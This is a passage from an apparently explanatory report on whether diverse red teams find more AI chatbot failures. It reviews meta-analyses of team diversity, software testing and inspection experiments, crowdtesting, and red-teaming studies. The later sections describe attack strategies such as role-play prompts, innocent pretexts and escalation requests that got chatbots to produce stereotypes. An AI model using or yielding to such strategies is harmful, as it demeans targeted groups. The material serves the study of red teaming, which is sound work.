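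In these experiments, dissent works by changing what other people think, whereas an attack works on a machine. If the pharmacist gets the chatbot to give the adult dose for a child, the failure is real whether or not she believes the chatbot is dangerous. Her sincerity may matter more when she has to persuade the company that an output is unacceptable. A product manager can easily dismiss an objection to a stereotype if he thinks the tester raised it only because she was paid to. Believing that the system is unsafe might also make a tester search harder, but these experiments did not examine that.

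### Is there such a thing as group intelligence?

Some groups may be better at working together than others. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a range of tasks that included puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. This general factor was only weakly correlated with the average or highest intelligence of the members. It was correlated with how well members read other people's emotions, how equally they shared the conversation, and how many of them were women.

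Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart groups of smart people*, tested the claim in three studies with 312 people and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Members' individual intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and neither the number of women nor equal turn-taking predicted the results. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and concluded that how a group works together predicts this factor better than its members' skill does. This is a much larger body of evidence, but it isn't an independent check because Woolley is a co-author.

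An interacting red team should recruit people who listen and share the conversation if Riedl and colleagues are right, or the most able people if Bates and Gupta are right. Neither result is an argument for diversity. The link between group performance and the number of women isn't evidence for gender diversity either, because if performance keeps rising with the number of women, the best group has no men. Riedl and colleagues attribute the link to women's higher average scores on reading emotions, a skill that a recruiter could test directly.

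### The average effect of team diversity

Researchers have also studied thousands of existing teams, from student project groups to company boards, to see whether the more diverse ones perform better. A meta-analysis averages the results of many such studies. *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) is the largest. It covers 615 reports published between 1961 and 2023, drawn from a literature search in 13 languages.

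Wallrich and colleagues also summarise the earlier meta-analyses, including those by Horwitz and Horwitz (2007), Joshi and Roh (2009), Bell and colleagues (2011), van Dijk and colleagues (2012) and Triana and colleagues (2021). The table gives the average correlation between each kind of diversity and performance. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Meta-analysis | Studies (effect sizes) | Job-related | Demographic | Cognitive or "deep-level" |
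|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horwitz and Horwitz | 35 (78) | 0.10 | not significant | – |
| Joshi and Roh | 39 (117) | 0.04 | −0.03 | – |
| Bell and colleagues | 92 (323) | positive for professional function, at most 0.1 | negative for gender and ethnicity, at most 0.1 in size | – |
| Van Dijk and colleagues | 146 (612) | 0.05 | −0.02, not significant | −0.01, not significant |
| Triana and colleagues | 94 (280) | – | – | −0.01, not significant |
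| Wallrich and colleagues | 615 (2,638) | positive, below 0.1 | positive, below 0.1 | positive, below 0.1 |

A correlation of 0.05 is very small. If diversity and performance both follow bell curves, the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams will perform better about 51.6 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.1, this rises to 53.2 per cent. If team ratings average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, then at a correlation of 0.05, teams one standard deviation above the mean in diversity would average 70.5 points.

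Job-related diversity, meaning differences in function, tenure and sometimes education, has a small positive correlation with team performance in every meta-analysis that covers it. For demographic and cognitive diversity, the average correlations are zero or slightly negative in earlier meta-analyses and slightly positive in the one by Wallrich and colleagues. They had far more data, so their positive averages are statistically significant, but they call all three correlations "insubstantial", meaning below 0.1. They advise that promises of widespread performance gains may not be the best argument for diversity programmes, and add that the moral and legal case for equal opportunities does not depend on the result.

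An average near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. Wallrich and colleagues cite one study in which US federal agencies with more ethnically diverse staff performed better and another in which they performed worse. They found more positive correlations for complex tasks and for tasks that required creativity, and red teaming is both complex and creative. Bell and colleagues found the strongest positive effects in teams that design and develop products. A meta-analysis by Stahl and colleagues (2010) found no link between cultural diversity and overall performance, but a correlation of 0.16 with creativity. That effect is modest, and means that the more diverse of two teams would be the more creative one about 55 per cent of the time.

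Newer work examines what happens inside teams. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues, in *It's about the process, not the product*, combined 406 effects from 38,304 teams. They expected demographic diversity to help teams by prompting more thorough discussion of information, and to harm them by dividing members into "us" and "them". They found more of this division in demographically diverse teams. Qu's 2024 dissertation, *Deep-level team composition predicting team processes and effectiveness*, combines studies of characteristics such as personality. It suggests that organisations should help existing teams develop, because assembling a team for better performance is often impractical.

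### What the averages do not measure

These meta-analyses use "cognitive" differently from Hong and Page. Wallrich and colleagues count differences in personality and level of education as cognitive diversity, but two people can differ in both and still test a chatbot in the same way. A pharmacist and a security engineer, whose methods differ a great deal, would count as diverse mainly because of their jobs. For a red team, the column on job-related diversity is therefore closest to what the theorem and the probability model describe, and its results are the most consistent. Wallrich and colleagues expect the effects of job-related diversity to depend heavily on the task, which is a reason not to apply the average directly to a new kind of work.

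The measure of success differs too. The studies mostly use ratings by team members or managers, along with outcomes such as productivity or financial results, and seldom count the distinct problems a team finds. A manager who doesn't know how many failures a chatbot has can't judge what share of them the testers found, but can see whether they delivered their report on time and got on with each other, so a team that argues a lot may get a worse rating even if it finds more failures. The teams in these studies also usually interact, so a benefit from varied knowledge and a loss from poor communication could cancel out. An average effect near zero is therefore evidence against the claim that diverse people work better together, but only weak evidence against the claim that people who search differently find different failures.

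The results also depend on how performance was measured. Van Dijk and colleagues found significant effects only in subjective ratings of performance, although they had less data on objective measures. In Horwitz and Horwitz's analysis, diversity looked better when teams rated themselves than when managers rated them. By contrast, Hülsheger and colleagues (2009) found that job-related diversity was associated with objective results and independent ratings, but not with self-ratings. Raters may score diverse teams too high because they believe in them, or too low because they dislike working in one.

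Most of the teams were not formed at random, so the cause of any correlation is uncertain. A successful company may attract a wider range of applicants, which would make diversity look helpful. If managers give the hardest projects to mixed teams, diversity will look harmful. Bell and colleagues found a clear negative link with gender and ethnic diversity in studies of real workplaces and no link in laboratory studies. Something about the workplace, such as how colleagues or managers treat minorities, could produce the negative link, or laboratory groups may not last long enough for problems to develop.

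Publication bias is a further risk. With 40 teams, a correlation must be at least 0.31 to be statistically significant. If journals published only significant positive results, the published average would be above 0.31 even if diversity had no effect. The real averages are much lower, so the bias can't be that extreme, but a milder version could easily produce a correlation of 0.05. Wallrich and colleagues criticise most earlier meta-analyses for not examining this bias rigorously. They checked for it with several methods and report that their main results hold up. Their study was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before anyone knew the results, so they could not choose an analysis to suit the conclusion.

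The evidence on when diversity helps is weaker than the evidence on its average effects. Van Dijk and colleagues tested such conditions with a median of only 13 effect sizes per test, and Wallrich and colleagues warn that running many tests on so little data may produce more false findings than true ones. The larger dataset reduces this problem, and it also shows the advantage for complex and creative tasks that some earlier analyses found.

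## Software testers, reviewers and bug hunters

The meta-analyses mostly covered ratings of team performance. Software researchers have often counted the distinct defects people find in the same program or document, which is much closer to measuring a red team's coverage.

Suppose a company has one pharmacist test its chatbot for ten hours, then adds a nurse and a security engineer for ten hours each. The three together find twice as many failures as the pharmacist found alone. The increase could come from the team's variety, the extra people or the extra hours. To isolate the effect of variety, the company would have to compare the mixed team with three pharmacists working ten hours each. To separate the effect of extra people from that of extra hours, it would also need to test one pharmacist working 30 hours. Few studies make all these comparisons.

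### More people and more hours

Mäntylä and Itkonen (2012), in *More Testers*, had 130 students on a testing course at Aalto University in Finland look for defects in a text editor. The researchers had planted some of the defects, and others were real. In the first year, 79 students had two hours for each of two sets of features. In the second year, 51 students tested only the second set and could take as long as they liked, averaging 9.9 hours. All the students worked alone, and their marks depended on the number of defects they found and the quality of their reports.

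Mäntylä and Itkonen then combined the students' lists in 10,000 random orders to see how many distinct defects a nominal group of each size would find. The table shows the averages for the second set of features, which had about 54 known defects.

| Testers | Hours each | Total hours | Distinct defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 19.3 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 49 | 25.4 |
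| 25 | 2 | 50 | 35.6 |

Testers who took five times as long found about 50% more defects, while five testers with two hours each found two and a half times as many as one tester with two hours. The testers were students on the same course who hadn't been chosen for variety, and most had little or no professional testing experience. So if a mixed team of five beats a single expert, that doesn't show that the mixture helped, because adding almost any four people might have had the same effect.

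Each added tester finds fewer new defects as the group grows. If every defect had been equally easy to find, five students testing for two hours each would have found about 29 defects and ten would have found 42. They actually found 19 and 26, because they kept finding the same ones. Even after 40 students, though, one more still added 0.3 defects on average, because many defects were found by only one or two students.

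Mäntylä and Itkonen also compiled 13 sets of results from software testing, document reviews and usability evaluations. Adding a second person raised the number of defects found by 25 to 78 per cent, and by about half on average. In most of these comparisons, the second person doubled the total hours spent.

An experiment with professionals did not find this gain. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) covers 88 inspections over 18 months at Lucent Technologies, where developers were building a compiler for telephone switching software. In a code inspection, colleagues read a programmer's code to look for defects. The researchers randomly assigned each piece of code one, two or four reviewers from a pool of 11 experienced developers, and one or two rounds of inspection. Neither the number of reviewers nor the number of rounds made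 a significant difference to how many defects the inspections found, though some combinations took much longer.

This is surprising, because Porter and colleagues also report that reviewers often found completely different defects, and separate finds should add up. One possible reason is that the measure was noisy. Nobody knew how many defects each piece of code contained, so the researchers compared defects found per thousand lines, which also depends on how bad the code was. With 88 inspections divided among several arrangements, a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. Reviewers may also have worked less hard when they knew that three colleagues were reading the same code, as people did in some of the brainstorming experiments. The students in Finland had no such temptation, because each was marked individually.

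### The same hours, more people

A company with a fixed budget has to choose between a few people testing for a long time and many testing briefly. In Finland, five students working two hours each found 71 per cent more defects than one student working about ten hours. Two students working two hours each found slightly more than that one student, in less than half the combined time.

Mäntylä and Itkonen give four possible reasons. Different people find different defects, a deadline makes them work faster, people stop noticing defects after hours of looking at the same thing, and students without a time limit may have kept testing long after it was worthwhile. Only the first reason is about differences between people. The two groups also came from different years, and the first worked in a supervised classroom while the second worked unsupervised and reported their own hours. The 71 per cent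 therefore includes the effects of both the deadline and splitting the work.

When readers had no deadline, dividing the same hours among more of them brought almost no advantage. Biffl and Halling (2003), in *Investigating the defect detection effectiveness and cost benefit of nominal inspection teams*, used results from people who read documents describing what software should do. According to Mäntylä and Itkonen, who count 180 readers in these data, one reader found 18 per cent of the defects in four hours, and two readers with two hours each found 16 per cent. One reader found 21 per cent in six hours, and three with two hours each found 22.5 per cent. However, the two-hour readers could read for as long as they liked, and the researchers counted what they had found after two hours. Someone who expects to read all afternoon may spend the first hour getting an overview.

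*How many individuals to use in a QA task* (Mäntylä, Petersen and Pfahl, 2012) treats choosing the number of people as an optimisation problem and applies this approach to data from an earlier experiment with students. The best number depended on the budget and on how the chance of finding each defect changed with time. Two invented chatbot failures illustrate why the change over time matters.

- One tester in five would notice the first failure within minutes, and the others would never notice it. A single tester has a 20 per cent chance of finding it however long the test lasts. Five testers have a chance of 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent.
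- The second failure appears only after four hours of building up a complicated conversation. Five testers with two hours each will never find it, while one tester with ten hours might.

An offensive stereotype might be a failure of the first type, and a way around well-built safeguards might be a failure of the second. A red team that worked only in short sessions would be good at finding the first type but bad at finding the second, whoever its members were.

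### Duplicates and invalid reports

Extra testers also produce more reports for someone to read. In Mäntylä and Itkonen's experiment, a report could describe a new defect, repeat one that another student had found, or be invalid because the defect did not exist or nobody could understand the description. The figures below come from their published averages for the second set of features.

| Testers | Hours each | Distinct defects | Duplicates | Invalid reports |
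|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 11 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 25 | 31 | 22 |
| 25 | 2 | 36 | 154 | 44 |

The last two groups each spent about 50 hours testing. The group of 25 found ten more defects but also filed about 155 more reports. If each report takes ten minutes to read and classify, the company needs another 26 hours to review the larger group's reports. Comparisons that hold testing time equal leave out this extra review time, which can be more than half of the testing time.

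Mäntylä and Itkonen look for the best group size with a measure from information retrieval, the F-score:

F = 2EV / (E + V)

Here E is the share of known defects that the group finds, and V is the share of its reports that are useful. The score is high only if both are high. The best group size was always more than one. For two-hour testers on the second set of features, it was 17 if the company could sort out duplicates with no effort, and five if a duplicate was as burdensome as an invalid report. For testers with unlimited time, the best sizes under the same two assumptions were seven and three.

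These numbers depend on treating a missed defect and a wasted report as about equally bad. When Mäntylä and Itkonen gave more weight to finding defects, larger groups did better. A company worried about its chatbot giving instructions for a weapon would probably read hundreds of duplicate reports to avoid missing one such failure, but it might stop much earlier for minor errors in tone.

Duplicates are useful too. They confirm that a defect is real and that others can reproduce it, and they often contain details missing from the first report. They may also indicate how many users will run into the defect. Chao's estimate of how many failures remain depends on duplicates, so a team that discards them loses this information as well.

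### How little two people agree

People who examine the same product find different problems, which usability researchers call the evaluator effect. Hertzum and Jacobsen compared several usability studies in a review summarised by Mäntylä and Itkonen. The average evaluator found between 18 and 73 per cent of the known problems, depending on the study, and the median was 33 per cent.

The results for one and two people in the 13 data sets also show how much any two of them agree. If one person finds 22 per cent of the problems on average and two find 33.5 per cent between them, both must have found the same 10.5 per cent. That is 31 per cent (10.5/33.5) of all the problems the pair found. The table gives this agreement for six of the data sets, alongside the agreement to expect if the two people's finds were independent.

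| Task | One person finds | Two people find | Agreement | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading requirements for two hours | 9% | 16% | 13% | 5% |
| Testing the text editor for two hours | 14% | 22% | 26% | 8% |
| Usability of a banking system, novices | 22% | 33.5% | 31% | 12% |
| Same system, usability specialists | 40.5% | 62% | 31% | 25% |
| Same system, usability specialists who also know the field | 59.5% | 81% | 47% | 42% |
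| Testing small programs | 58% | 72% | 60% | 41% |

Two people often find mostly different problems. In the first five rows, more than half of the problems the pair found had been missed by one of them, so a second person is usually worth having. But in every row, and in the other seven data sets, the two people agree more than they would if their findings were independent. Low agreement therefore doesn't prove that people search in unrelated ways. Two weak testers would agree on very little even if they searched in the same way, because each of them misses most of the problems.

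In 1986, Knight and Leveson found that versions of a program written separately by different programmers failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Reviewers of documents also tend to miss the same defects. *Improving Software Reliability in Nuclear Power Plants via Diversity* (2025) cites an experiment by Kantorowitz in which one team of three students found 35 per cent of the defects in a requirements document. If nine such teams had missed defects independently of one another, together they should have found 1 − 0.65⁹, or 98 per cent, but they found at most 78 per cent. The 2025 paper attributes the shortfall to the students' identical training and methods. That may be part of the reason, but some defects are hard for almost everyone to find, so a more varied set of reviewers would probably also have found less than 98 per cent.

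Some blind spots seem to be common to people in general. Mäntylä and Itkonen report that Fry and Weimer (2010) found people reading code notice an unnecessary statement over five times as often as a missing one. If the same is true of chatbot testing, testers will tend to overlook a missing warning, like the one left out of the Tagalog reply to the nurse. Telling testers to look for omissions may help more than hiring different testers.

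### Different methods

Studies that compare mixed and uniform teams of the same size have mainly created the mixture by giving people different methods.

Wood and colleagues (1997) compared students who tested small programs with different techniques. Two of their techniques were designing tests from what the program should do and designing tests from the structure of its code. Mäntylä and Itkonen summarise the results:

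| Testers | Defects found |
|---|---|
| One | 56.5% |
| Two using the same technique | 72.1% |
| Two using different techniques | 74.8% |

Adding a second tester, and with them another set of working hours, brought a gain of 15.6 percentage points. Having the two testers use different techniques added only 2.7 more. A company that compared one tester with two testers using different techniques would see a gain of 18.3 points and might credit it all to variety, which contributed about a seventh of it.

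Other experiments found larger effects. Biffl and Halling report that teams combining different ways of reading a document were considerably more effective than teams using only the best one, for every amount of time they examined. Above a certain team size, choosing the right mixture mattered more than adding another reader. Mäntylä and Itkonen put that size at five, but say the difference was statistically significant only in teams of eight or more, and then only by a lenient standard. In teams of fewer than five, adding a reader mattered more. The teams were nominal, so these results are about combining lists. Biffl and Halling calculated them with a probability model.

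*Improving Software Reliability in Nuclear Power Plants via Diversity* describes the most direct test, an experiment in which 23 engineering undergraduates at Ohio State University looked for defects in software requirements. They used two methods, which the researchers chose because they have so little in common. In one, students worked through a checklist of questions. In the other, they used a tool to build a model of the software, ran it through scenarios that the tool generated, and examined the results. After training and practice, each student inspected short, medium and long documents. The researchers then combined the students' individual lists of defects to form teams of two and four. The table shows the estimated share of defects that every member of a team would miss.

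| Team and document | All checklist | All modelling | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, short | 15% | 5% | 3% |
| Two people, medium | 50% | 26% | 22% |
| Two people, long | 53% | 29% | 25% |
| Four people, short | 5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Four people, medium | 32% | 15% | 4% |
| Four people, long | 37% | 14% | 7% |

Modelling worked much better than the checklist, but replacing half of the modellers with checklist users reduced the share of missed defects in all six cases. The improvement was small for teams of two, but mixed teams of four missed half as many defects as teams of four modellers on long documents, and about a quarter as many on medium ones. Modelling found more cases where something was missing or unnecessary, while the checklist found more incorrect statements.

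The probability model predicts this when a weaker tester finds the failures that a stronger one misses. But the comparison holds only the number of people equal. The sessions had no time limit, so one method may have taken longer. The statistical tests also treat the pooled teams as independent observations. Twelve students using one method can form 66 pairs, but each student appears in 11 of them, so the pairs provide much less evidence than 66 independent ones would.

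Using different techniques helped much less in Wood and colleagues' data, possibly because the techniques had more in common, or because a single tester already found more than half of the defects in such small programs. A red team whose two halves use different but similar lists of jailbreak prompts should probably expect the smaller gain.

Giving people different roles also varies what they look for. In perspective-based reading, each reviewer reads a document from the viewpoint of someone who will use it, such as a designer or a tester. *Using Inspection Technology* (2000) reports an experiment in which teams using this approach found 58 per cent of the defects in software design documents, compared with 43 per cent for teams using checklists. The difference could come from the variety of viewpoints or from more careful reading, since someone who reads as a tester has to think about how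 to test each part. Comparing these teams with teams whose members all took the same viewpoint would show which explanation was right.

Dividing up the work removes redundancy. Suppose two reviewers each have a 50 per cent chance of finding any defect when both look for everything. Together they find 75 per cent. If they divide the types of defect between them, each has to find more than 75 per cent of the defects in their own types for the team to do better. Porter and colleagues suggest that this may be why few organisations use specialised roles, since many practitioners think losing the redundancy is too risky.

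### Different backgrounds

The 2025 experiment also compared pairs of computer science students, pairs of electrical engineering students, and pairs with one of each. Within each comparison, all the students used the same method.

| Document and method | Two computer scientists miss | Two electrical engineers miss | One of each miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, checklist | 16% | 13% | 15% |
| Medium, checklist | 46% | 44% | 48% |
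| Long, checklist | 55% | 56% | 57% |
| Short, modelling | 4% | 3% | 6% |
| Medium, modelling | 25% | 26% | 27% |
| Long, modelling | 22% | 24% | 25% |

Mixing the degree programmes didn't help. In five of the six comparisons, the mixed pairs missed slightly more defects than either kind of uniform pair, though none of the differences were statistically significant. A plausible explanation, given in the paper, is that the students' shared knowledge mattered more than their degrees, because they had all just had the same training in finding defects, used the same method and read the same documents.

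*Improving Software Reliability in Nuclear Power Plants via Diversity* goes too far, however, in concluding that the two kinds of team perform equally well. It claims that the tests were unlikely to miss a real difference, but its own figures suggest otherwise. For the pairs that used modelling on short documents, the statistical power was 12 and 18 per cent, so tests like these would miss a difference of the observed size more than 80 per cent of the time. The experiment is evidence that the degree programme has less effect than the method, but weaker evidence that it has no effect.

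It also tests only one kind of background. An electrical engineer and a computer scientist with the same checklist may well look for the same defects, but a pharmacist and a computer scientist can recognise different errors. Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius studied this second kind of difference by asking software testers to think aloud while they worked. The testers used their knowledge of the system and its field of use to decide whether a result was a defect, and would have missed numerous defects without it. Mäntylä and Itkonen distinguish the ability to recognise defects from the choice of what to test, which also varies between people, and say that their own experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Its participants all knew what a text editor should do, so differences in specialist knowledge probably mattered less than they would for a medical chatbot.

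Specialists in the field don't always find more problems. In a usability study by Følstad, people who worked in the field each found 25 per cent of the problems, while usability experts each found 40 per cent. Groups of five found 55 and 68 per cent respectively, which narrowed the gap from 15 percentage points to 13. But each group contained only one kind of evaluator, so the results don't show whether a mixed group would have found more than five usability experts.

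Attempts to choose varied teams by psychological type have had little success. Mäntylä and Itkonen cite a study of software reviews by Miller and Yin (2004), which used the Myers-Briggs personality test. Personality type did not explain differences in how many defects people found, and did not help build better teams. In another study, evaluators with a cognitive style called field independence found significantly more usability problems than others. That would be a reason to hire more people with that style, rather than a mixture.

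These experiments formed teams by technique, degree programme, occupation or psychological type. None compared teams that differed in gender, ethnicity, age or nationality. The degree programme experiment is still a warning to anyone who recruits by those traits, because degree programme seemed likely to reflect differences in knowledge, yet it made no detectable difference.

### Reviewing with and without a meeting

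In a traditional software inspection, reviewers first read the code or document alone, then meet to go through it together. Many organisations assume that this discussion uncovers defects that nobody would find alone.

For design inspections at AT&T, Votta (1993) measured what share of the defects on the final list had first come up at the meeting. The average was about 5 per cent. In a later study of more than 100 code inspections, also at AT&T, the average was 33 per cent, and individual meetings ranged from 0 to 80 per cent.

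McCarthy, Porter and colleagues tried to explain the difference in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*. They learned that some developers searched for defects before the meeting, while others only got to know the code and left the search for the meeting. The second group will find more defects at meetings, even if they find no more overall. According to notes on 40 per cent of the code inspections, only 30 per cent of the defects found at meetings came out of a visible discussion. Reviewers may have found many of the others simply because the meeting made them look at the code again.

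They therefore ran an experiment with 21 graduate students, in teams of three, who inspected two requirements documents, one for a water-level monitor and one for a car's cruise control. In some teams, the students prepared alone and then searched for defects at a meeting. In others, they searched alone and then met. In a third arrangement, they searched alone twice and did not meet. Each stage had the same time limit for every team. The teams without a meeting found 46 per cent of the known defects on average, those that searched before meeting found 23 per cent, and those that only prepared before meeting found 19 per cent.

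The gap is probably smaller than these averages suggest. Four of the five inspections without a meeting were of the water-level document, in which teams found more defects whatever method they used. On that document, teams without a meeting found 47 per cent of the defects, while the other two methods, each used by only one team, found 38 and 29 per cent. The experiment includes only 13 inspections, because one team dropped out, and McCarthy and colleagues say this is too little data for definite conclusions.

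Meetings can also lose defects, when someone finds one alone but it never reaches the team's list. In this experiment, the loss was about 5 per cent for teams that searched and then met. Porter and colleagues describe another experiment with graduate students, in which such losses cancelled out the few defects that meetings added.

Some defects might still take a discussion to find. Nine of the 42 defects in the water-level document, and three of the 26 in the other, came up more often in teams that met, but with so few teams, this could easily be chance. McCarthy and colleagues calculated that meetings would have to raise the chance of finding such a defect by about half before an experiment could reliably detect the difference. A red team has the same difficulty telling whether a particular failure came from two people talking or would have turned up anyway.

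This evidence is only about finding defects. Porter and colleagues mention that inspections may also help a team share information and train new members, but they did not measure these benefits. A meeting may be worth holding for those reasons even if people find almost no defects in it.

### Crowds that choose their own work

On crowdtesting platforms, companies post software and anyone who has signed up can choose to test it and send in reports, whereas students and employees test what they are assigned. *Crowdtesting* (2018) analyses 218 tasks that one of the largest Chinese platforms closed in May and June 2017. Testers sent in 46,434 reports, an average of 213 per task. The average task uncovered 26 distinct bugs, or about one for every eight reports.

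In most tasks, new bugs came in quickly at first and then dried up, and later reports mostly repeated earlier ones. The paper looks for the point after which 20 reports in a row contain nothing new:

- In 52 per cent of the tasks, no new bugs appeared after this point.
- In 39 per cent, a few more appeared.
- In 9 per cent (19 tasks), the count rose sharply again.

The platform usually closed a task after a fixed period, such as five days, or a fixed number of testers, such as 400. The researchers tried eight rules for closing tasks earlier. The simplest, which closes a task after a set number of consecutive reports with no new bug, worked best. It kept a median of 91 per cent of the bugs and saved 49 per cent of the cost. Methods that estimate the number of undiscovered bugs from the overlap between reports, including some of Chao's, did worse. Porter and colleagues had also given up on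 such estimates, because their reviewers' findings often did not overlap at all.

The 91 per cent is a share of the bugs the crowd eventually found, not of all the bugs in the software. The rule also counts all bugs equally, so the 9 per cent it misses could include serious ones. A company testing a chatbot could use a rule like this to decide when to stop paying a particular crowd.

Self-selection makes the record hard to interpret. Testers choose which tasks to join and when, so they probably pick software that they know or that seems likely to contain easy bugs. A company may therefore get good testers for an ordinary phone app but very few for specialist medical software. The data omit anyone who tried a task, found nothing and left without sending a report, so 400 recorded testers may represent far more than 400 attempts. Testers who arrive on the fourth day may also differ from those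 who came on the first. When bug counts rose again in those 19 tasks, the cause might have been newcomers with different skills, or the same sort of testers moving on to another part of the software.

Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders who report security holes, have a similar problem. A researcher who reports several holes in a week and then stops may have run out of ideas or found a programme that pays better. If a newcomer then reports a new hole, it may be because they search differently, or just because someone is working on the system again. To tell which, a company would need to know what methods each person used and how many hours they spent, including people who found nothing. A company that pays only for successful reports has no reason to collect this information, but one that employs its own testers can ask them to record it.

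## Does a red teamer's identity change what is found, or how it is judged?

None of the experiments on software testers compared teams by gender or ethnicity. In January 2024, Google DeepMind compared people who differed in both. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 attackers in the United States tried to make a proprietary language model misbehave in 8,360 dialogues, and 286 people, most of whom had also been attackers, judged the results. The model is long out of date, but the comparison is still useful because it varied identity separately for attackers and judges.

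### Attackers from inside and outside the group

A program wrote the instructions for each attack, specifying which rule the attacker should get the model to break, how aggressive to be and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking up facts. For rules about hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes, the instructions also specified a target, such as women, Asian people or Black men. The attacker then chose a topic and talked to the model for about 16 turns on average.

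Weidinger and colleagues assigned half of the attacks on each group to members of that group and half to outsiders. They expected members to know more about the insults and stereotypes aimed at their group, and so to write attacks more like those of real abusers.

| Result of the attack | In-group attackers | Out-group attackers | p-value | Rough 95% range for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
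| Model broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 | −9 to +3 points |
| Model broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 | −1 to +13 points |

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if membership made no difference. Neither gap meets the usual standard of 0.05, and they point in opposite directions. The last column is calculated from the published rates and p-values, because Weidinger and colleagues give neither the number of attacks behind each rate nor a power calculation. The p-values imply a few hundred attacks on each side, but a study would need about 1,500 on each side to reliably detect a difference between 35 and 40 per cent. A very large advantage for insiders is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is possible. The ranges should be wider if the test treated dialogues by the same attacker as independent.

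These rates don't measure coverage either. Insiders and outsiders could succeed equally often while eliciting different stereotypes. To check this, someone would have to sort the successful attacks by the failure each exposed and compare the insiders' list with the outsiders'.

The instructions also removed one way in which identity could matter. Weidinger and colleagues warn that attackers tend to draw on their own limited experience, which leaves blind spots. But their study assigned targets, so a white man could not overlook stereotypes about Black women if he was told to elicit them. Assigning targets also revealed that the model was more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about some combinations of race and gender than its behaviour towards each race and each gender separately would predict. A company can therefore direct attackers to a group without recruiting from it, provided someone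 thinks to put the group on the list of targets.

### What lived experience puts into a prompt

Being the target of a prejudice may still help an attacker write better prompts. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Many Koreans look down on these universities, and the word for them, *jibangdae*, is derogatory. Each participant had 45 minutes to get a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT, to produce stereotypes about people like themselves. They made 82 attempts and rated 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful.

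Many prompts came from the participants' own lives. One private tutor had heard from older students that parents in a certain district wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. He asked the chatbot to play a parent who interviews a *jibangdae* graduate and then phones a friend to talk about him. The chatbot added insults that weren't in the prompt, including that the tutor looked shabby and spoke without confidence. When a reply hurt in a familiar way, other participants asked a follow-up question that pushed further in the same direction.

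The study has no comparison group for its 63 per cent success rate, because every participant belonged to the targeted group. Kim and colleagues also gave everyone prompt templates, such as one telling the chatbot to play a prejudiced character, and most participants kept them open while they worked. One participant read up on published jailbreaking techniques instead. Outsiders with the same templates might have done as well, and Kim and colleagues leave that comparison to future research.

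Participants believed that outsiders couldn't ask such deep questions. That is plausible for a foreigner who has never heard of the stereotype. Graduates of prestigious Seoul universities would be a harder test of this belief, because they know the stereotype too and may have heard what people say about regional graduates when none are present, something the tutor had to imagine.

The participants also judged their own attacks. Those who were more sensitive to bias had more successes, with a correlation of 0.49. This could be because they wrote better attacks or because they counted more replies as harmful. With only 20 people, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.76.

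The results for particular strategies are just as uncertain. Giving the chatbot an innocent reason for the request, such as preparing a friend for hurtful remarks, worked in all six attempts. If its true success rate were the overall 63 per cent, six successes in a row would happen about one time in 15. Asking the chatbot to be more aggressive worked in all nine attempts, but attackers probably did that mainly when a conversation was already going well for them.

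### The cost to members of targeted groups

Kim and colleagues gave participants psychological questionnaires before and after the task.

| Measure | Change after the task | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of being stigmatised | rose | 0.71 |
| Regard for one's own group, and belief that others value it | fell | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | no significant change | – |
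| Positive feelings | no significant change | – |

The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. If the changes follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.08 means about 86 per cent of participants were more distressed after the task than before. The drop in regard for the group is the least certain of the four changes, as it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

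Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame and passive acceptance of the chatbot's replies about them. Some participants took the replies as society's opinion, because the chatbot was trained on so much human writing. One said, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Failed attacks comforted some people because the chatbot's replies had defended them, but one man whose attacks all failed felt ashamed of having repeatedly tried to make it call him inferior.

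Participants also said they were proud of their successes and felt they were protecting others like them. Most were willing to take part again, and 14 thought 45 minutes was too short. People can find this work worthwhile and still be hurt by it, so a tester's enthusiasm is weak evidence that the work is harmless.

The harm could be greater in a commercial exercise, which may lack the safeguards Kim and colleagues used. They turned away seven applicants with possible signs of trauma, monitored participants for distress, offered a guided meditation and let anyone stop early with full pay. They did not follow up with participants, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

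The study had no control group, so it is also unclear how much of the harm comes from belonging to the targeted group. Outsiders might also feel worse after spending 45 minutes getting a chatbot to produce insults. But they would be much less likely to lose regard for their own group, so that part of the harm probably falls on insiders.

### Who sees a violation

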